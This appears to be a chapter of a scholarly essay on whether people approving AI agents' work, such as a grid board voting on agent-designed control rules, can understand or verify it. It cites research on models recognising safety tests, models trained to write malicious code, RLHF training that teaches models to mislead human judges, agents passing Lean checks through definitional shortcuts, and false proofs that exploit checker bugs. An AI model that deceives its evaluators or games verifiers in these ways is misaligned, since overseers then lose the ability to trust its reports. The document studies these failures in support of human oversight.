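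Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a good reason not to reject an agent merely because its self-reports are imperfect. But the board had other grounds for trusting its engineers. With the agents, it has little to go on besides their explanation, so it needs that explanation to be faithful.

The errors may also differ in direction. The shoppers had nothing to gain by hiding the effect of position. If training rewarded an agent for answers that people approved of, its explanations are likely to err towards what people approve of. Engineers may also slant their explanations to please a board, but not all in the same way, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training.

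Nisbett and Wilson discovered that position affected which stockings shoppers chose by comparing the shoppers' choices with their explanations, not by interviewing them more carefully. The operator's manager could test the agent in the same way, by giving it the same bids in reverse order and seeing whether it still rejected the uninsured firm and chose the same winner. If the winner changed, he would know that the order mattered, whatever reasons the agent had given.

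### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation against the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the activity at one layer would change the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, either next or later. The researchers averaged these effects over a thousand texts so that the result reflected what a pattern of activity generally leads the model to write, rather than its effect in one context. The lens turns the activity at any moment into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to write but may never write.

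When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read buggy code, the lens showed that the model had detected the bug. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with those words, the model sometimes showed new harmful behaviour. They also examined two models deliberately trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, the lens detected "secretly" and "trick".

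These words play a part in the model's reasoning. When the researchers blocked this part of the activity, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the activity that the training had added undid most of the improvement. This suggests that a model uses some of the same internal activity to reason and to describe its reasoning, which a faithful explanation would require.

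The lens does not give a full causal report. Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect and incomplete, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts, doesn't involve this activity at all. If an agent's preference for the first bid worked automatically in the same way, the lens might show nothing.

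The operator would also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies selling leading models do not usually give their customers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method on published models. For other models, the board would depend on the supplier to run the test and report the result honestly.

The most useful finding for the chair would be a mismatch between the agents' internal processing and their explanation. If words such as "exploit" and "simulator" kept appearing in that processing while the agents wrote two pages about protecting customers, her engineers would have a good reason to investigate. But if the agents had never simulated a heatwave together with the loss of a line, they would not know about the flaw, so neither an inspection of their internal processing nor an entirely faithful explanation would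 reveal it.

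## Whether reading an explanation gives the approver understanding

Suppose the agents' two pages are true and give the reasons that actually produced the design. The chair of the grid operator's board reads them and votes yes. She may have understood something that supports her vote, or the pages may only have persuaded her. She may not be able to tell which, because both feel like being convinced. The difference shows when a proposal is bad, because a reader who understands it should be more likely to reject it, while one who is merely open to persuasion will accept more of whatever is well explained.

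### What an experiment has to show

Researchers test whether explanations help people understand AI advice by giving them a mix of right and wrong advice and explaining it to only some of them. If explanations help people judge the advice, those who get them should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong.

Better decisions with explanations don't by themselves show that people understand what they are approving. In an invented example, a reader without explanations accepts 70 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice. With explanations, she accepts 85 percent and 55 percent. The gap is 30 percentage points both times, so she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. But if the advice is right nine times in ten, her share of correct decisions rises from 69 to 81 percent, only because she accepts more advice that is usually right.

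Many early studies had this weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI system would have done better without the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would therefore have looked like a benefit.

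A fair test therefore needs an AI system about as good as the people it advises, and a comparison group that gets the same advice without explanations. Even then, higher discrimination would not prove that readers understood the matter, since they might have learned to spot a telltale sign of bad advice. But if explanations don't raise discrimination, they haven't helped readers tell when to refuse.

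### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues ran such a test with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions, close to people's accuracy without the AI. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

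On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when the AI also explained its choice. People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanation did not improve accuracy further. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

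For the law questions, a member of the research team wrote the explanations in the style of a test preparation book, with a short argument for every possible answer. The readers who followed wrong advice had read a competent human argument for it, so better writing by AI systems would not solve that problem.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its choice improved people's accuracy by 5 percent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of these mistakes for themselves, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less. If so, explanations did least harm where readers could already judge the answer, which the chair can't do with the settings.

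These tasks were small and the stakes were low. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to an approver's job. In it, 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners reviewed 48 real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The entries proposed ways to make health care more equal, and each screener decided which should go on to the next round. Screeners judged some entries without help and others with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, given either by itself or with a written rationale.

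Some of the criteria were matters of fact, and others depended on the screener's opinion. The rationales did not significantly change how often screeners followed GPT-4's advice to reject an entry on factual grounds. On matters of opinion, where screeners had no fact to check the rationales against, they followed advice to reject 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were no more resistant than the other screeners.

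Following advice more often would improve decisions if the advice were good. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions by the same 228 people, reports that people screened better with either kind of AI help than alone. But they did no better with rationales than with bare recommendations, even though they complied more when given rationales. Screeners were persuaded by how convincing the text was and how consistent it was across criteria.

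A newer version of the study is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice, and led screeners to turn down more entries that an independent panel of experts would have passed. The panel can be wrong, particularly on matters of opinion, but these results are some evidence that the rationales made people follow bad advice they would otherwise have resisted.

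A 2026 experiment summarised by ScienceToStartup varied how persuasive the written explanations were. More persuasive explanations did not make decisions meaningfully more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. Explanations increased people's reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the most persuasive ones may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which is the ability an approver needs.

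### Something the reader can check

Some kinds of explanation have done better. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds. One listed the features that influenced a prediction and how much each counted. The other showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

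Half of the 26 participants used facts such as age, education and occupation to guess whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged every case first on their own, then again with the AI's prediction and one kind of explanation. The published counts show how often each participant's answer agreed with the AI's.

| Type of explanation | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
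|---|---|---|
| Features, before seeing the AI's answer | 48 of 65 | 25 of 39 |
| Features, after | 56 of 65 | 32 of 39 |
| Examples, before seeing the AI's answer | 47 of 65 | 21 of 39 |
| Examples, after | 59 of 65 | 24 of 39 |

With the list of features, people agreed with eight more right predictions and seven more wrong ones, while with the examples they agreed with twelve more right predictions and only three more wrong ones. Their discrimination was about 0.04 with features and 0.29 with examples. Examples also led to more correct answers in the other task, guessing people's professions from short biographies (71 percent, compared with 64 percent for features).

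Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory because the study had so few participants. Nobody in the study saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so some of the extra agreement may have come from the prediction itself. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

Participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of what made the difference. One complained that highlighted words made them "think less". In the biography task, participants who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer ten times after seeing its features. In four of those cases, the person disagreed with the explanation and followed the AI anyway. Examples left people freer to form their own view first, and sometimes taught them something. One participant noticed an organisation mentioned in a similar biography, realised it had to do with teaching, and changed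 a guess of "psychologist" to "teacher".

The examples also showed where the AI tended to fail. In the income task, participants rejected the AI's wrong prediction in 11 of 13 cases when it had been wrong about both similar people, but in only 3 of 17 when it had been right about both. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing how the AI had done on similar cases, which helps a reader judge how far to trust it but doesn't explain why its answer is right or wrong. The chair could still use that kind of record. If the agents showed her the two past failures most like a heatwave with a lost line, with their simulator's prediction and the actual outcome for each, she could judge whether to trust the simulator in that situation.

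In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested two other things a reader can check, sources and contradictions. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

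| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues did not find a reliable difference between the two increases, so the apparent small improvement in discrimination may be chance. Sources did make a reliable difference, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. When an explanation accompanied the sources, agreement with wrong answers went most of the way back up.

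Sources help only if people use them or at least notice when they are missing. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources and didn't open them. The people who opened sources may also have been more careful to begin with.

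Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways too, but 19 people said they had rejected answers because the explanations contradicted themselves.

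Anyone can see that 213 is about half of 430, but Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions may have little effect in a long, technical text where noticing them takes specialised knowledge. Newer models may also make fewer elementary mistakes than the ChatGPT of 2024, and the mistakes that remained would then be harder for a non-expert to catch.

Lumbroso also takes the experiments by Bansal, Chen and Kim to show that explanations with nothing to check persuade readers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers do better, he says, when the explanation gives them a source to open or an inconsistency to notice. The evidence broadly supports him, but a reader can check a source without understanding the proposal. Someone who looks up the population of Brazil can correct Theta's answer without learning anything about why Theta gave it.

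### Why readers think they have understood

An explanation can make people less likely to ask questions, even when it has taught them little. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 65 percent of people said they would ask a follow-up question when Theta gave only a wrong answer, compared with 28 percent when it added an explanation without sources. People who got the explanation were also more confident in their own final answers, although slightly more of those answers were wrong. The board members who found the agents' two pages clear may have stopped asking questions for the same reason.

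Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a general form of this mistake in a 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Most gave themselves lower ratings the second time, and the ratings fell again after they had to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

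The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. People judged fairly accurately whether they knew a country's capital, the plot of a film or a procedure such as baking biscuits. Rozenblit and Keil thought explanations were different partly because people rarely have to give them, and so rarely find out that they can't. It is also harder to tell whether an explanation is complete than whether one knows a capital city, because a device such as a lock can be explained at many levels. Someone who understands the top level may think she also understands those beneath it. This mistake is more likely when the device is in plain view, because people confuse what they can see with what they know.

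A written explanation gives its reader similar reasons for overconfidence. While the chair has the two pages in front of her, she can look up the answer to nearly any question about them, and she may mistake what is on the paper for what she knows. The pages also explain only the top level of the design, which she can fully understand without knowing anything about how the settings work. If she had to write out what the control system would do in a particular failure, she would probably discover the gap in her understanding.

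Few approvers make that effort unless something forces them to. According to Chen and colleagues, one common theory of why explanations fail is that readers don't engage with them and instead trust the AI because it can explain itself. Earlier studies they describe support this, finding that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of deferring, and that measures that slow them down can make their reliance on AI more appropriate, though they enjoy the work less. But lack of effort can't fully explain the failures, since the participants who thought aloud were clearly paying attention and features still misled them.

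People sometimes prefer not to know the reasons for a decision. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans, with the help of an AI's predictions about who would default. They avoided looking into the AI's rationale when it would cause them moral discomfort. A board member might have a similar reason not to ask which districts lose power first, and an explanation she doesn't read can't give her understanding.

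Professionals who know the subject also look for ways to avoid the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used AI agents. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated a successful test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues concluded that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, so many approvers elsewhere will probably find an agent's work harder to follow.

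### Training on human approval

The explanations discussed so far persuaded people by accident, but training may also make an AI system more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. When the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, the training rewards answers that look right.

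Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model, either before or after this kind of training, had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. After the training, people mistook wrong answers for right ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

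Nobody intended to make the models deceptive. After training, they defended wrong answers about the passages with selected or invented evidence and consistent arguments. Some of their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that the human judges tried. Training of this kind would lower the chair's discrimination, meaning her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, even if nothing about her changed.

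The experiment used fairly small models and gave people little time, so its numbers can't be applied to a board with weeks to deliberate. Later evidence suggests that more questioning may not be enough to protect an approver. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research called *Persuasion Bombing*, in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model could push back and try to persuade them to accept it. A board that questions the agents about their design might therefore receive a second round of persuasion and mistake it for verification.

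AI systems can also now be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This weakens Goldman's suggestion that a novice can judge two experts by how well each answers the other, because if a system could argue equally well for either side, its good answers would give the chair no reason to infer that it knew more. But persuading someone to give to charity is different from explaining a control system, and the result doesn't show that agents use this skill when they write explanations.

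Lumbroso raises another possibility, which he has not tested. If people see many explanations meant to win their approval, they may come to treat every explanation as an attempt to steer them, and stop learning from the honest ones. They would then be harder to persuade but no better at telling good proposals from bad.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can gain understanding from an AI system comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether the best human players could learn something new about chess from it.

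When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that were present when it examined the line it preferred and absent when it examined a worse one, and called each such pattern a concept. They then discarded concepts that did not seem new compared with human play, and those that could not be taught. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

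Four leading grandmasters took part in the final stage. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They could then study the same positions with the moves AlphaZero preferred. Last, they tried new positions based on the same concepts, without help. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The grandmasters must have learned something from the first positions that they could apply to the new ones, because the new positions had different answers and remembering AlphaZero's earlier ones would not have been enough. Hills considers this ability to apply what one has learned to other cases the most demanding part of understanding why. No one told the grandmasters in words what the concepts were, so they worked them out from examples, as some of Chen's participants did with the biographies.

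The result is encouraging but limited. Only four people took part, and no comparison group practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. Answers were also marked right when they matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who had learned to imitate AlphaZero would have scored well even where it was wrong. That is a minor worry in chess, given AlphaZero's record, but a board could not assume that the agents' preferred settings were the right ones.

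Unlike the chair, the grandmasters committed to a move before they saw AlphaZero's, practised on several positions for each concept, and took a final test that they could fail. Committing first let them find out where their own view had gone wrong. People in the experiments on explanations usually got a few sentences and a decision to make, and many never learned whether they had been right. Feedback alone isn't enough, though. Bansal's participants learned after each review whether they had been correct, and explanations still didn't improve their results.

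The learners' expertise also mattered. A grandmaster can look at an unfamiliar move and see many of its consequences, so the examples only had to supply what she was missing. A casual player shown the same moves might have learned nothing. At the grid operator, the control-room engineers are most like the grandmasters. They could predict what the new rules would do in a simulated failure, compare their prediction with the result, and try again on failures they had not seen. This might teach them something about the design that no explanation had. The chair could learn in the same way to judge which customers suffer in a shortage, but not to understand the settings.

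The method also works only for concepts that can be taught. Schut and colleagues removed the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn, so the grandmasters' success isn't evidence about whether people could learn those. An engineer may be able to learn a few of the ideas in several thousand interacting settings from good examples, but much of the rest may work for reasons too complex for anyone to hold in mind.

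## Checking a decision without understanding it

The board will vote on the new control rules long before anyone understands all of the settings. Instead of understanding the design or trusting the agents, the chair may be able to have someone check the design. Verification means establishing that a result meets a stated requirement, with or without understanding why it does. For example, a person who could never solve a hard sudoku can verify a finished one by looking for repeated digits.

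Tests check a requirement only in the cases somebody tries, so even 10,000 simulated failures could miss the heatwave flaw. A proof covers every case, but mathematicians have argued for fifty years about whether to accept proofs that a machine has checked and no person has followed.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that if some maps needed a fifth colour, the smallest such map would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that none could occur in such a map. The checking took over a thousand hours, according to Asterisk's *Automating Math*, and nobody could have repeated it by hand.

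The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. He thought people who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem were relying on something like an experiment. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who publishes ordinary proofs for years and then starts announcing results that he says he has checked himself. The other Martians admire him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko allowed that we have better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon, but he thought trusting either was an appeal to authority.

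Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, mathematicians who used a computer had only found a new way to check. His reply became more convincing in 2005, when Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a general-purpose program could check from beginning to end, so sceptics no longer had to trust software written for this one theorem.

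### How Lean checks a proof

Gonthier used a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written as computer code. The best known today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language. A part of Lean called the kernel then accepts each step of the proof only if a fixed set of logical rules permits it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the kernel is deliberately small so that people can audit it. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

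Human referees sometimes cannot fully check a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal spent years on it but could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

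### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written about 372 groups of problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said one of the results would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. Other papers were hard even to read. A mathematician writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible.

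Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, though counts differ. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count 162 machine-verified papers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. None of the three had a Lean proof. One would expect this if Lean catches such errors, but three papers are too few to show much.

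Two months before the release, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had proposed in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that a proof "that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. He would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Verification is only the second of his five stages, after finding a proof. Mathematicians then have to explain the proof, accept it into their own work and eventually build it into the textbooks.

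DeMillo and Lipton are harsher, and now say that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all. In their view, it conveys only whether the theorem was verified, and no ideas that anyone could apply to another problem. In 1979 they had argued, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) takes a more moderate view of machine proofs. It argues that mathematicians can have every reason to trust a formal certificate and still lack an explanation of why the theorem holds.

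Much of this criticism concerns what mathematics is for. If mathematicians want understanding, a proof that provides none has failed them even if it is correct. A grid operator mainly wants to prevent blackouts, so a reliable yes-or-no answer about whether a design could cause one would be very useful, even without an explanation. But DeMillo and Lipton also ask who checks the definitions and who checks the checker, and a board would need answers to both questions.

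### Proving something other than what people meant

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the first problem with Leonhard Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces, which states that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside gives 4. Euler had in mind shapes without holes or hollows, but he had no definition that excluded shapes with them, and mathematicians took another century to write one.

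A proof assistant uses whatever definition it is given. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for containing a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof. A simple search finds the placeholder, but recognizing a wrong definition requires a person who knows the subject.

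In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed OpenAI's release four days after it came out and found no confirmation that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that people had still not systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a reader who studied the paper to understand the verified proof was studying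 the wrong argument. The chair could make the same mistake if she assumed the agents' two pages described a design that somebody had verified separately.

### Checking the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug that let Lean's kernel accept any statement, including false ones. De Moura, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says the developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report on 28 July.

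The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs. According to de Moura, the two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof passed nanoda only in a version that was a week out of date. This contradicts DeMillo and Lipton, who attribute the failure to blind spots that the programs shared. A second checker therefore still helps, because a false proof has to get past two different programs. But the case also shows that a person or an AI system can build a proof that passes both. In its release note, Lean (2026) recommends that anyone who has to allow for malicious proofs update both programs.

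Checking a checker is at least more manageable than checking each proof. A few experts can examine one kernel for everyone who uses it, and each bug they fix improves every later check. The chair would be relying on these experts, but she would have better grounds for that than for relying on agents that are new to her grid.

### A limit the board could verify

Suppose the agents prove that under the new rules no power line carries more than 1,000 megawatts, whatever combination of equipment fails. The operator runs the proof through two independent checkers, and both accept it. The chair now has excellent grounds to believe that the several thousand settings keep every line within that limit, even though she can't follow the settings herself.

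She doesn't yet know that 1,000 megawatts is the right limit. Power lines cool less well in hot weather and sag as they warm, so a line that can safely carry 1,000 megawatts on a mild day might safely carry only 900 in a heatwave. The flawed design could stay within the limit in every case and still black out the city in a heatwave, and no checker would find a fault in the proof.

The limit also doesn't cover everything the board wants. For example, rules that cut off every customer at the first sign of trouble would keep all the lines under 1,000 megawatts. And the proof is about a mathematical description of the grid, so it offers no protection if the operator's records give the wrong capacity for a line.

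All of these gaps are in the requirement or the description of the grid, and people can look for them without reading the settings. The chair could ask whether 1,000 megawatts is safe on the hottest day, and any engineer who knows the lines could tell her.

### Being convinced by someone you don't trust

In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a claim by questioning a prover who may know far more and may be lying, rather than by checking a finished document such as a Lean proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985.

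In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She can test his claim as follows.

1. She shows him both balls, one in each hand.
2. She puts them behind her back and secretly either swaps them or doesn't.
3. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour, he is right every time. If they are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This is also a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that she learns nothing except that the claim is true. She already knew whether she had swapped the balls, and she still can't tell which one is red. A supplier could use a more elaborate zero-knowledge proof to show that its control rules respect a limit without revealing the settings.

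The woman always accepts a true claim and almost never accepts a false one, so her discrimination is nearly 1 even though she cannot see the difference she is judging. But if one of the balls has a scratch, her friend can pass the test with two red balls, because the test verifies only that he can tell the balls apart, not that they differ in color.

Interactive proofs can also settle claims about more cases than anyone could check. Suppose 30 things can go wrong on the grid, in over a billion possible combinations, and the agents claim that none of these combinations causes a blackout. In principle, an engineer can write a formula that equals 1 for a combination that causes a blackout and 0 for any other, so the agents are claiming that its values for all the combinations add up to 0.

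The sum-check protocol tests such a claim one variable at a time. In the simplest case there are two variables, *x* for a heatwave and *y* for the lost line, and the design fails only when both happen. The formula is then *x* × *y*, which equals 1 in one of the four combinations. The true total is therefore 1, and agents who claim 0 are lying.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of *y*, with *x* left open. The honest answer is *x*, which gives 0 without a heatwave and 1 with one. That would expose the lie, so the agents have to send a different expression, such as 0.
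2. She picks a random number for *x*, say 7, although it has no physical meaning. The agents' expression commits them to a total of 0 where the true total is 7.
3. She asks for the formula with *x* fixed at 7 and *y* left open. The honest answer is 7*y*, but to stay consistent the agents have to lie again, perhaps with another 0.
4. She picks a random number for *y*, say 4, and works out the original formula herself. It gives 28 and the agents' expression gives 0, so she has caught them.

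The agents escape detection only if a random number makes the false expression equal the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so with a billion numbers to choose from, this hardly ever happens. With 30 variables, the verifier needs 30 rounds and one calculation of her own instead of a billion calculations. In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to a very wide range of problems, including who would win certain games if both sides played perfectly. In practice, the difficulty is writing the formula for a real grid and checking that it matches what the board means by a blackout.

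### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

Few of the decisions people approve can be written as a formula. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a looser version of the same idea, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human decides who won. A judge who cannot examine a whole design may still be able to settle one narrow point. If one system says the rules are safe, the other can name the heatwave in which they would fail, then the line that would overload, until the two disagree only about how much that line can carry. The proposal relies on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

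In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could support their arguments with checked quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong side. It also helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when their only advantage was better reasoning. The chair's difficulty is partly one of reasoning, since she could have every setting in front of her and still not follow them.

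Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the most serious known difficulty in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong, even if he doesn't know which one. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the wrong step either. If there are 1,000 steps and the judge checks ten at random, she has a 1 percent chance of finding the wrong one. The honest debater can insist that the argument contains a mistake, but a dishonest debater would say the same about a sound argument. Lean avoids this problem by checking every step, which is possible only when all the steps are formal.

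Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The second debater estimates how likely each step is to be right, instead of having to find the bad step, and the first debater has to show that the estimates are wrong. They proved that an honest debater can win under certain conditions, one of which is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Long chains of steps can easily break this condition. If 1,000 independent steps each have a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37 percent chance of being right, but if each step has a 99.99 percent chance, the whole argument has about a 90 percent chance.

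Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and rewarded a large model for convincing it, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes with wrong ones. People with little time also became better at judging the large model's solutions, whereas training it only to be correct had made its solutions harder for people to check. Wen and colleagues found the reverse when they trained models on human approval. But Kirchner's team knew the right answers to all the training problems, and the large model gained only about half as much accuracy as it otherwise could have.

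### Whether verifying is enough for authority

The case of the colour-blind woman is good evidence that an approver can have real authority over something she doesn't understand. If she buys the balls only when her friend passes the test, her decision depends on whether his claim is true. The same would be true of the chair if she voted for the new rules only because a proof showed that they met a requirement she had chosen. Her vote would depend on whether the rules met that requirement, and the agents could not change it by writing a more persuasive two pages.

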